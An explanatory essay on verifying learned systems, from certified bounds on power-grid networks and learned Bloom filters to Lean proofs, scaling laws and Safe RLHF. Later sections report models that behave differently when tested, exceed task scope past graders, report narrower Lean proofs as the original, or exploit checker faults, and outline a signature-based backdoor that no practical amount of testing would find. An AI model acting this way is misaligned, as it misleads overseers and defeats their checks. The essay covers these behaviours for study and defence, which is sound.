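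A verifier answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether y stays below a given value. To find the worst case, Giraud and colleagues repeat the question in a binary search. For the small network, starting with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.5, the search runs as follows:

1. Is y at most 0.75 everywhere? The verifier proves it, so the ceiling falls to 0.75.
2. Is y at most 0.375 everywhere? The verifier finds that x = 0 gives 0.5, so the floor rises to 0.5.
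3. Is y at most 0.625 everywhere? The verifier proves it after a split, and the ceiling falls to 0.625.

The search stops when the floor and ceiling are close enough or time runs out, and it returns the ceiling. If the verifier cannot determine in time whether the true maximum exceeds a given value, the search raises the floor to that value anyway. The final ceiling is still valid, but it may be far above the true maximum.

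Giraud and colleagues say they verified a constraint when they have computed an upper bound on how far the network can violate it. The network provably satisfies the constraint only if this bound is zero.

### Test results beside certified ceilings

Giraud and colleagues compared two neural network designs on benchmark grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The first, a power network, predicts the active power and voltage of each generator, and a conventional solver then computes the other voltages and flows from the power-balance equations. Solving these equations is much easier than finding the cheapest settings, so this design is still 40 to 140 times as fast as full optimisation. The second, a voltage network, predicts the voltage at every bus and calculates everything else from formulas, which makes it 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as full optimisation.

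They generated 55,000 demand scenarios for each grid and kept 5,000 for the final test. They trained each design twice, once with ordinary penalties on the training examples and once with an extra penalty on the worst violation that CROWN's bounds allow anywhere in the input region. The extra penalty lengthened training by at most 42%. All sixteen networks scored at least 95.8% on a measure of how close their costs came to the solver's.

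The next table shows the largest amount by which any generator exceeded its active power limits. The unit is a reference power, usually 100 megawatts.

| Grid and design | Worst in tests, ordinary | Worst in tests, extra penalty | Ceiling, ordinary | Ceiling, extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 57 buses, voltage network | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
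| 118 buses, power network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 118 buses, voltage network | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses, power network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 300 buses, voltage network | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses, power network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 793 buses, voltage network | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the ceiling. For the voltage network on 793 buses with the extra penalty, it is between 76 and 466 megawatts over the limit. Without the extra penalty, the ceiling is 382,000 megawatts, or 29 times the entire grid's normal demand, which is too loose to be useful.

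The power networks kept every generator within its active-power limits in all 5,000 tests, to two decimal places. By the rule of three, violations should affect at most about 0.06% of cases drawn in the same way. On 300 buses, however, the proven upper bound on the violation is still 1,650 megawatts. The network may never come near that figure, but neither the tests nor the proof rules out a rare and very large violation.

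The table below gives the worst test result and the ceiling for each of the other limits, both for networks trained with the extra penalty.

| Design and limit | 57 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses | 793 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power network, line flow | 0.00 / none | 0.13 / none | 1.77 / none | 0.47 / none |
| Power network, reactive power | 0.00 / none | 0.00 / none | 0.40 / none | 0.00 / none |
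| Voltage network, line flow | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.61 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 2.12 |
| Voltage network, reactive power | 0.20 / 3.90 | 0.18 / 2.53 | 0.67 / 9.22 | 0.54 / 6.72 |
| Voltage network, bus voltage | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.38 | 0.08 / 0.37 | 0.05 / 0.35 |

"None" means that the method cannot produce a ceiling. The power network relies on an iterative solver for line flows, reactive power and the voltages at buses without generators, and bound propagation cannot pass through the solver's iterations. The power networks' largest violations in tests were line overloads on 300 buses, so this design has no certificate for its largest violations. Its generator voltages do have ceilings, from 0.00 to 0.10.

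The networks with the extra penalty have 24 ceilings if active power and generator voltages are also counted. Only two are zero, those on generator voltages for the power network on 118 buses and on line flows for the voltage network on 57 buses. A ceiling of 0.35 for bus voltages means a voltage could be outside its permitted band by up to 35% of its rated value. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this may still be too high for widespread use.

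### What the extra penalty achieved

The extra penalty lowered the ceilings much more than it improved the test results. For the voltage network on 793 buses, the ceiling on generator power fell by a factor of about 800, but the worst violation in tests hardly changed. For the power network on 300 buses, the worst line overload in tests rose from 1.20 to 1.77.

One explanation is that the penalty removes severe violations that random tests rarely find. Another is that it trains the network to be easy to bound, which reduces the proven maximum violation even if the true worst case stays the same. Probably both happen, but the two effects cannot be separated using the published figures. Either way, a smaller proven maximum gives a stronger guarantee to someone who needs a certificate.

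The penalty also makes the voltage network less accurate. On 793 buses, the network met on average 89.5% of the active demand at individual loads without the penalty, and 84.9% with it. For reactive demand, the figure fell from 81.7% to 72.0%. None of the ceilings covers this mismatch, so the network can have a certified bound on every line flow and still predict voltages that do not meet customers' demand.

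Giraud and colleagues consider violations of generator limits less serious than the others, because an operator can cap a generator's output. Capping removes that generator's violation, but it also changes the power balance, so other voltages and flows change too. The ceilings for the network's original output then no longer apply.

The penalty acts on the average violation, so it can leave a few components open to large violations. In the voltage network on 118 buses, more than 70% of the generator constraints had violation ceilings below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator's ceiling was 10.83%. An operator should therefore ask for the ceiling of each component.

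### The limits of verification

Finding the exact worst case of a neural network is NP-hard. An older method gives each ReLU unit a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to an integer-programming solver. This method is exact but scales badly, and the products in the power equations often make the problem intractable.

Products also loosen the faster bounds. If two numbers each lie between 0 and 1, the tightest straight-line bounds on their product allow anything from 0 to 0.5 when both are 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. A voltage network's power flows contain many such products. Some lines also magnify real errors, and on a line with very low impedance, a 1% voltage error can become a current error of 50 times the reference value.

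The proof also applies only to a stated input region, which in the tables is every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. If demand leaves this range, or a line fails and changes the grid's equations, the certificate no longer applies. The region also includes combinations that may never occur, such as half the loads at 60% and their neighbours at 100%, whereas loads in the test data tend to rise and fall together. Including these combinations can make a ceiling pessimistic, but it also means the ceiling covers unusual days that are missing from the data.

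Shrinking the region lowers the ceilings. Giraud and colleagues narrowed it in steps until every load was fixed at 80%. For the power networks, almost all the ceilings fell close to zero, and the highest was 5% of its original value. But a certificate for a single demand pattern is of little use, because running the network once would show the same thing. The voltage networks kept large ceilings even in very small regions, which Giraud and colleagues attribute mainly to the products and the limited computing time.

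Finally, someone has to write the property as a formula. A line rating is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for "overlooks no tumour" that a verifier could check against an X-ray classifier.

The tool in these experiments, αβ-CROWN, combines line bounds with branch and bound, and a 2025 extension lets it handle products of voltages. It can compute upper bounds on constraint violations for networks with up to 750 hidden units, but most of these bounds are too high to prove that the grid stays within its limits. Training with the extra penalty lowers them enough to be informative. Larger models are much harder to verify. GridSFM, the network that Bhan and colleagues built for grids of many shapes, has 15 million parameters, roughly twenty times as many as the largest network in the verification study.

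### Repairing the output

An engineer can correct each of a network's answers before anyone uses it, instead of proving that the network never breaks a constraint. The network supplies a first guess, and a conventional solver looks for a nearby point that meets every constraint.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of the European grid with 9,241 buses. Their network starts from the simplified linear solution and predicts a correction. Its output layer keeps the generators' voltages and active power within their limits, so these need no verification. They compared three ways of solving 100 test cases:

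| Method | Time per case | Limits met | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver alone | 8 s | all | – |
| Network, then repair by the solver | 5 s | all | 0.07% |
| Network, then power-balance equations only | 0.2 s | all but reactive power | 0.60% |

Without repair, the network was 40 times as fast as the solver, but the worst reactive-power violation averaged 0.66 units per case. With repair, it met every limit and was only 1.6 times as fast.

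Chen and colleagues allow up to a week of training, so that an operator can update the network weekly. An operator who makes a decision every five minutes makes 2,016 a week, so saving 3 seconds on each saves 1.7 hours. Repair therefore makes sense when the operator needs an answer a few seconds sooner or has far more cases to solve.

They also removed lines from the grid and reran the faster version. The average worst violation stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, but they left out 11–13% of the line failures because the simplified problem had no solution or the power equations were close to breaking down. The excluded failures may well include those an operator most needs to study.

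Bhan and colleagues obtained a larger saving on a grid with 10,000 buses. After adjusting GridSFM with 100 solved examples, they used its output both for projection, which finds the nearest feasible point without considering the cost, and for a warm start, which runs the full optimisation from that output.

| Method on 10,000 buses | Steps to finish 90 of 100 cases | Median speed-up | Extra cost |
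|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation from a standard start | 295 | 1 | – |
| Warm start from the network | 87 | 3.3 | 0% |
| Projection | 45 | 6.4 | 0.57% |

Each step takes about half a second, so projection takes about 23 seconds and full optimisation about two and a half minutes. The speed-ups in this table are measured in solver steps, and a step may take longer with one method than another.

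The benefit depends on the grid and the quality of the guess. On a grid with 6,470 buses, a warm start from GridSFM gave almost no gain. Projection was 3.2 times as fast, but its solutions cost 2% more. Guesses from a simpler model led to feasible solutions that cost 33% more on the same grid. On a grid with 10,000 buses, the solver could repair only 8 of 100 guesses from the simpler model within 600 steps.

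Bhan and colleagues also prove that projection gives a unique answer, and that a small change in the guess changes this answer only slightly, as long as the guess is close enough to an optimal solution. The required closeness depends on the grid's lines and on how nearly the constraints conflict around that solution. An operator does not know the solution in advance, so cannot check this condition before running the repair.

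Every answer accepted after repair meets the limits, because the solver checks them, but repair may fail to produce an answer. In both studies it succeeded in all 100 tests with the best network. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to 3% of similar cases, or about 3,100 times a year at one decision every five minutes. The solver reports each failure, so the operator knows that the settings must come from another source.

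## Adding a check or fallback that carries the guarantee

Repaired grid settings meet every limit because a conventional solver has checked them, even if the neural network's prediction was poor. Engineers can use the same design elsewhere, with a learned part that makes the system faster or smaller and a conventional part that guarantees the property that matters. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it holds even if the training never converged.

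### A filter that loses no keys

Suppose a web browser checks every address a user opens against a list of a million dangerous ones. To save memory, it can replace the list with a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a set that returns either "possibly in the set" or "definitely not". The members of the set are called keys.

The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a key, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns an input into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an address, the program computes its positions the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the address can't be a key, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, the address may be a key, or it may be a false positive whose bits were set by other keys. With 9.6 bits per key and seven hash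 functions, about 52% of the bits end up as 1, so a harmless address has a probability of 0.52⁷, or about 1%, of being a false positive. For a million keys, this filter takes 9.6 million bits.

Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed putting a model in front of a smaller filter:

1. Train a model to score how likely an address is to be a key, and choose a threshold.
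2. Fix the model and run it on every key. Store the keys that score below the threshold in an ordinary Bloom filter, called the backup.
3. For a new address, answer "possibly in the set" if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, give the backup's answer.

Suppose the model catches half of the million keys and wrongly accepts 0.5% of other addresses. The backup has to store the other 500,000 keys. At about 11 bits per key, it takes 5.5 million bits and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The rate for the whole system is then

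0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 1%.

This matches the ordinary filter and saves 4.1 million bits, but the model has to fit into the space saved, which holds about 128,000 parameters at 32 bits each. The gain can be small. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) considers a model that catches half the keys, wrongly accepts 1% of other queries and uses 3 bits per key. With another 5 bits per key for the backup, the false-positive rate is 1.81%, compared with 2.14% for an ordinary filter of the same total size.

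### Which promise depends on the queries

The learned filter never rejects a key. Every key either reaches the model's threshold or is in the backup, so the filter always returns "possibly in the set" for it. This holds even if the model's weights are random, though the filter would then need a larger backup or produce more false positives.

The proof requires the program to use the same model for lookups as it used to build the backup, so retraining the model means rebuilding the backup from the full list of keys. Rounding can also cause the filter to miss a key, if the key scores just above the threshold on the computer that builds the filter and just below it on a user's phone. Storing keys that score slightly above the threshold in the backup as well prevents this.

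The learned filter's false-positive rate has no such guarantee. In an ordinary filter, the 1% rate holds for any harmless addresses people choose without knowing the hash functions, but in a learned filter the rate also depends on which addresses they look up. Mitzenmacher gives an example with 1,000 keys among the numbers below a million. Half the keys lie between 1,000 and 2,000, and the model accepts everything in that range, including about 500 numbers that are not keys. Queries spread evenly over the million rarely hit one of these non-keys, but queries restricted to the first 100,000 numbers hit them ten times as often. Mitzenmacher puts the total false-positive rate at 0.04% for the evenly spread queries and 0.22% for the restricted ones. Counting the 500 non-keys directly gives a larger rise, from about 0.07% to 0.52%.

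He also proves that if the test queries and future queries come from the same distribution, their false-positive rates will probably be close. This assumption is doubtful in security, because harmless addresses may resemble dangerous ones. If a tenth of all lookups are harmless look-alikes that the model accepts, at least a tenth of lookups will cause a false alarm.

Mitzenmacher's remedy is to put a second ordinary filter in front of the model. Suppose the model accepts half the keys and wrongly accepts 1% of non-keys, and the two filters share 10 bits per key. If all 10 bits go to the backup filter, the overall false-positive rate is 1.0%. Moving four of them to the front filter lowers it to 0.19%. A front filter with four bits per key lets through about 15% of non-keys, so the overall rate should stay near or below 15% even if the model wrongly accepts every non-key. This limit is weak,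 but it doesn't require future queries to resemble the test data.

### Searching from a predicted position

Algorithms with predictions use a model's guess to save time or money, and their guarantees depend on how wrong the guess is. The simplest example is binary search, which finds a name in a sorted list by repeatedly comparing it with the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain it. This takes at most 20 comparisons for a million entries.

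*Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) describes how to start from a predicted position instead. If the name comes later in the list, the program looks 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on places beyond the prediction until it passes the name. It then runs an ordinary binary search between the last two places it looked. If the name comes earlier, it does the same backwards.

Suppose the prediction is 100 places too early. After the first comparison, the program passes the name on its seventh jump, at 128 places. The name must be among the 63 entries between the last two jumps, and finding it there takes at most six more comparisons, for a total of at most 14.

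| Error of the prediction | Comparisons needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 10 places | 8 |
| 100 places | 14 |
| 1,000 places | 20 |
| 500,000 places | 38 |

The number of comparisons grows as about 2·log₂(η) for an error of η places, whereas ordinary search takes about log₂(n) comparisons for n entries. The prediction therefore saves time if the error is below roughly √n, which is 1,000 here. With the worst possible prediction, the search takes about 40 comparisons, twice as many as ordinary search. Rare large errors have little effect on the average. If 99% of predictions are 10 places off and 1% are 500,000 places off, the average is at most 8.3 comparisons. The program also finds every name in the list, whatever the model predicts.

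### Consistency and robustness

In other problems, a bad prediction can do much more harm. Suppose a firm can rent a machine for $1 a day or buy it for $100, without knowing how many days it will need the machine. Theorists call this the ski-rental problem. A firm that trusts a prediction of 90 days will keep renting, and if it then needs the machine for 1,000 days, it will pay $1,000 instead of $100.

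The competitive ratio is an algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the future. An algorithm is α-consistent if this ratio tends to α as the prediction error goes to zero. It is β-robust if the ratio never exceeds β, however bad the prediction is.

Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii give a rule with a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the prediction exceeds 100 days, the firm buys on day 100λ; otherwise it waits until day 100/λ. The firm pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right (consistency) and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong (robustness). With λ = 0.5, the firm buys on day 50 or day 200, and the limits are 1.5 and 3. With λ = 0.1, they are 1.1 and 11. With λ = 1, the firm buys on day 100 whatever the prediction and pays at most twice the lowest possible cost. A smaller λ risks more on the model, so a firm should choose λ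 from the model's measured errors on new data.

Researchers are extending these methods to other kinds of search. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024) lets the model predict a probability for each position, which suits a model whose prediction is split between two distant positions. *Tree Search With Predictions* (2026) moves from sorted lists to trees and more general graphs. In a tree, each query identifies the branch that contains the target.

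### Answers that come with a certificate

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate, extra information that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. Suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, with the equation 84 − 2 × 36 = 12 as its certificate. The checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides 84 and 36 must also divide 84 − 2 × 36, which is 12, so no common divisor can be larger. Only the checker needs a proof of correctness, because an answer that passes the check is correct however the model produced it.

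The matching problem from the second section also has certificates. On the path a–b–c–d, a model might propose the edges a–b and c–d, with the vertices b and c as the certificate. Every edge touches b or c, and the edges in a matching share no vertices, so no matching has more than two edges. All bipartite graphs have certificates of this kind, and general graphs have more complicated ones.

Some claims have no known short certificate. A program can check that a set of nodes is independent by going through the edges once. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that proves, for every graph, that an independent set is the largest, and most theorists believe none exists. A checker can therefore often guarantee that a solution is valid but not that it is the best.

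Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved mathematical problems chosen because a program can check a proposed solution. Most open questions in mathematics aren't like this, because the answer is usually a long argument.

### Machine-written proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant. To accept a proof in Lean, we have to trust its kernel, the small program that checks the proof, but not the person or model that wrote it.

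On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had formalised all ten arguments in an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, by writing them in Lean. Only about 42% of the main results in the October set had a formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

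OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the results that have not been formalised. Readers can judge those only by the model's track record and whatever experts have had time to check.

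### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what the author intended. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a dosing program has a safe upper limit. "There is a number that no patient's dose exceeds" is a useful claim. "For every patient, there is a number that the dose does not exceed" sounds similar but is true of any program, since the number can differ for each patient.

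Experts can make the same mistake. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a case from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The density bound contained a constant that could differ between packings, but the intended theorem needed one constant for all of them.

Kallel and El Louadi also measured OpenAI's August release. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, so a human auditor has to read less than 0.3% of the text. But the statements contain 218 custom definitions, many of which could have come from Lean's shared library. An expert has to compare each custom definition with the standard meaning. The release's own records describe it only as "agent-reviewed".

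A critic of one of the August results claimed that the groups the model had constructed lacked a property the theorem requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the critic can be right only if another definition is wrong or Lean's check failed. The formal proof therefore considerably narrowed the dispute, though it was still unresolved four weeks later.

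Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can fully take over checking a formal statement against its intended meaning. A program could only compare the statement with another formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. They are right that a person must make the final judgement, but software can make it easier. It can prove that a special definition agrees with the library's, or that the statement gives the right answer in known cases. If the developer can prove the same statement about a program known to give overdoses, the statement is too weak.

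*KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks statistics papers with Lean and language models, gives some evidence that review helps. On four test papers, 17 of its 19 verdicts matched an answer key or an outcome the key allowed. It also found the known errors in three published papers. The same language model working alone with Lean found those errors too, but it sometimes proved a narrower statement than the paper's and reported the original as proved. The study covered only 42 results in seven papers, too few to estimate error rates.

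### When the written proof differs from the checked one

Even if the formal statement is right, the checked proof may not be the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. The chatbot silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the formal proof even though the written one was wrong.

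Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five and so proves less. They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have produced two different proofs.

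This matters little to someone who needs only the final theorem. A mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result should take it from the Lean version or check the written argument separately. Lean also can't detect a missing citation. Experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used existing ideas without properly crediting them.

It is safer to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof. The formalisation leaderboard on Lean's website works this way, with careful review of each new problem and automatic checks of the solutions. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Bastounis et al., 2026) describes an audit procedure that starts by recording the exact claim and its assumptions, and establishing whether the proof must also follow the author's argument. Later changes need a person's approval.

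### What the approach requires

The check must be correct, including the software around the proof kernel. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), which used Lean to check properties of flight controllers, reports two faults in its own checking software. Rounding made one bound come out as 10,000 steps when the correct figure was 10,001. The other fault let a program print a fake report of the assumptions behind a proof, and the audit accepted a "proof" of a false statement. The software now uses exact arithmetic and reads the assumptions directly from Lean. Such faults are especially dangerous when a model searches for anything the checker will accept, because the model may find them before a person does.

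The check must also take little time compared with solving the problem another way. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. An extra 17 hours is modest for a famous theorem but far too slow for a web browser, which needs a check as simple as looking up a few bits.

When a check fails, the system needs an acceptable fallback. Giving no answer is acceptable when proving a theorem, but not when driving a car on a motorway. The fallback also needs enough capacity. If a hospital's program handles 10,000 cases a day and sends 2% to doctors, the doctors have 200 to review. If a change in the patients raised that share to 30%, the doctors would have 3,000, and the guarantee would fail unless the patients they couldn't get to could safely wait.

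Finally, there must be time to run the fallback. Suppose a model and its check take 1 second, the fallback takes 8, and 90% of the model's answers pass. The average time is 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 seconds, but the slowest answers take 9. If the deadline is 8.5 seconds, the combined system misses it in a tenth of cases, even though the fallback alone would always meet it. Starting the model and the fallback at the same time solves this, but means running both every time.

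## Judging language models whose requirements cannot be written as formulas

A separate check or fallback works only if someone can specify what it should check. Language models often have to meet requirements that nobody has managed to specify exactly. This matters more now that companies run these models as agents that use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps.

### Why the earlier checks weaken

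Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests, and requires the agent to stay within that task. The agent may edit the program but may not delete the test. Whether it may install a newer version of a shared library is harder to judge, because the answer depends on who else uses the library and what the company would have said if asked. Without an agreed formula for staying within the task, there is no property for a verifier to prove, and multiplier updates can only reduce someone's estimate of the violations.

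The set of possible inputs is also open-ended. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. An agent also reads web pages that other people may have written to mislead it, and its own actions affect what it reads next. Held-out tests and conformal prediction need test cases that resemble future use, but people keep finding new uses for a model after its release.

Developers usually replace the missing formula with a grader, often another language model that reads a record of the agent's actions and judges them. Suppose an agent goes beyond its task in 0.1% of cases, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million cases, it flags 900 real violations and 9,990 cases with no violation. The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. People can remove the false alarms by reviewing every flagged case, but they won't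 see the 100 violations that the grader missed.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. After 5,000 tests without a violation, the rule of three would still bound the violation rate in tests, but not in use.

### Forecasting the training loss

The training loss of a language model is much easier to predict than its behaviour. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller training runs, that forecasts the loss of a larger one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, obtained

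L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the loss in nats per token. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for a model of that size and that amount of data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same computation, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

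The fitted constants were less certain than they looked. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from the original paper's plots, and their fit raised the constant from 1.69 to 1.82. They also calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the true number was probably below 500. The two fits give similar forecasts for models like Chinchilla but different estimates of how much further the loss can fall.

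OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation, in which OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. This was impressive, but it relied on an observed regularity, not a theorem. Nguyen points out that such predictions in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies to objects on Earth and to the Moon.

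### Forecasting performance on particular tasks

A small, steady improvement in average loss can produce a sudden improvement on a task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake makes it fail. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.5% of attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time completes 61%. The average loss also doesn't show which tokens improved, and a task may depend on only a few of them.

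In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used model size and the amount of training data to predict the loss on a task's correct answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy. With small models that took about 1% of the target models' computation, they predicted accuracy to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. The average error on four other tasks was 6.9 points.

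Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how often such forecasts work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes, such as using a different validation dataset, could completely change the trend. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found that a simple power law described accuracy well on several popular benchmarks. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters, and the result held when the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed. The findings are compatible, because keeping the training recipe constant and choosing benchmarks where accuracy improves smoothly removes much of what makes the other cases unpredictable. Neither study forecast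 whether an agent would stay within its task.

The largest models give similar evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal losses and proposed that laboratories use them to set shared limits on development. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the average loss per token. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, they were measured on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code.

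| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | expects new abilities but does not know which |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47% between the first row and the third. This modest rise accompanied a large change in what the models could do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki admitted that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

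The measure also doesn't capture improvements made after the main training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. Laboratories divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the figures come from the company's internal code. A limit on the loss could still give early warning that a model needs closer examination, but a model that doesn't trigger the warning could still be unsafe.

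### Constraining the average cost

Developers usually adjust a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training raises the reward of the language model's answers. A single reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so it has the usual drawbacks of a weighted sum.

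Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model R on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C on judgements of harm, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for safe ones. The training problem is then to

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ −d,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and d is a safety margin that the engineer chooses. They trained the language model with multiplier updates. After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%.

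Dai and colleagues first required C ≤ 0 for every prompt and answer, but this was impractical to enforce, so they constrained the average of C instead. Safe answers can then offset harmful ones. Suppose d is zero and C is −1 for an ordinary safe answer and 50 for a severely harmful one. If 1% of answers are severely harmful and the rest are ordinary safe ones, the average is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49, which satisfies the constraint.

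A stricter constraint applies to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst answers only. With the same costs, the limits allow the following:

| Quantity that must not exceed 0 | Severe failures allowed per million answers |
|---|---|
| Average cost of all answers | 19,608 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% | 980 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% | 196 |
| Cost of every answer | 0 |

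*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) used CVaR and reported less toxic text on risky prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises violations prompt by prompt, so that overcautious answers to one question cannot offset unsafe answers to another. It reports better safety on nearly all prompts, but this experimental result does not guarantee safety on the next prompt.

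Random samples can also miss failures this rare. All these limits apply to the score from the learned cost model. If that model gives a harmful answer a cost of −1, even the strictest constraint in the table permits it, and training for a high reward may favour such answers.

### A proved limit on testing

Sampling more answers would not always help, because somebody can hide a behaviour where no practical amount of testing will find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret change to the input sets off. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

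1. A dishonest contractor trains an ordinary classifier and creates a pair of keys.
2. The contractor adds a component that reads the least significant digits of each input as a message and a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the network reverses its answer. Otherwise it gives the ordinary answer.
4. To get a loan approved, say, the contractor slightly alters the digits of an application so that they contain a valid signature.

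Finding an input on which the altered and ordinary classifiers differ would require forging a signature. If the best attack on the signature scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a billion billion tests have roughly a 3 in 10²¹ chance of finding such an input. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

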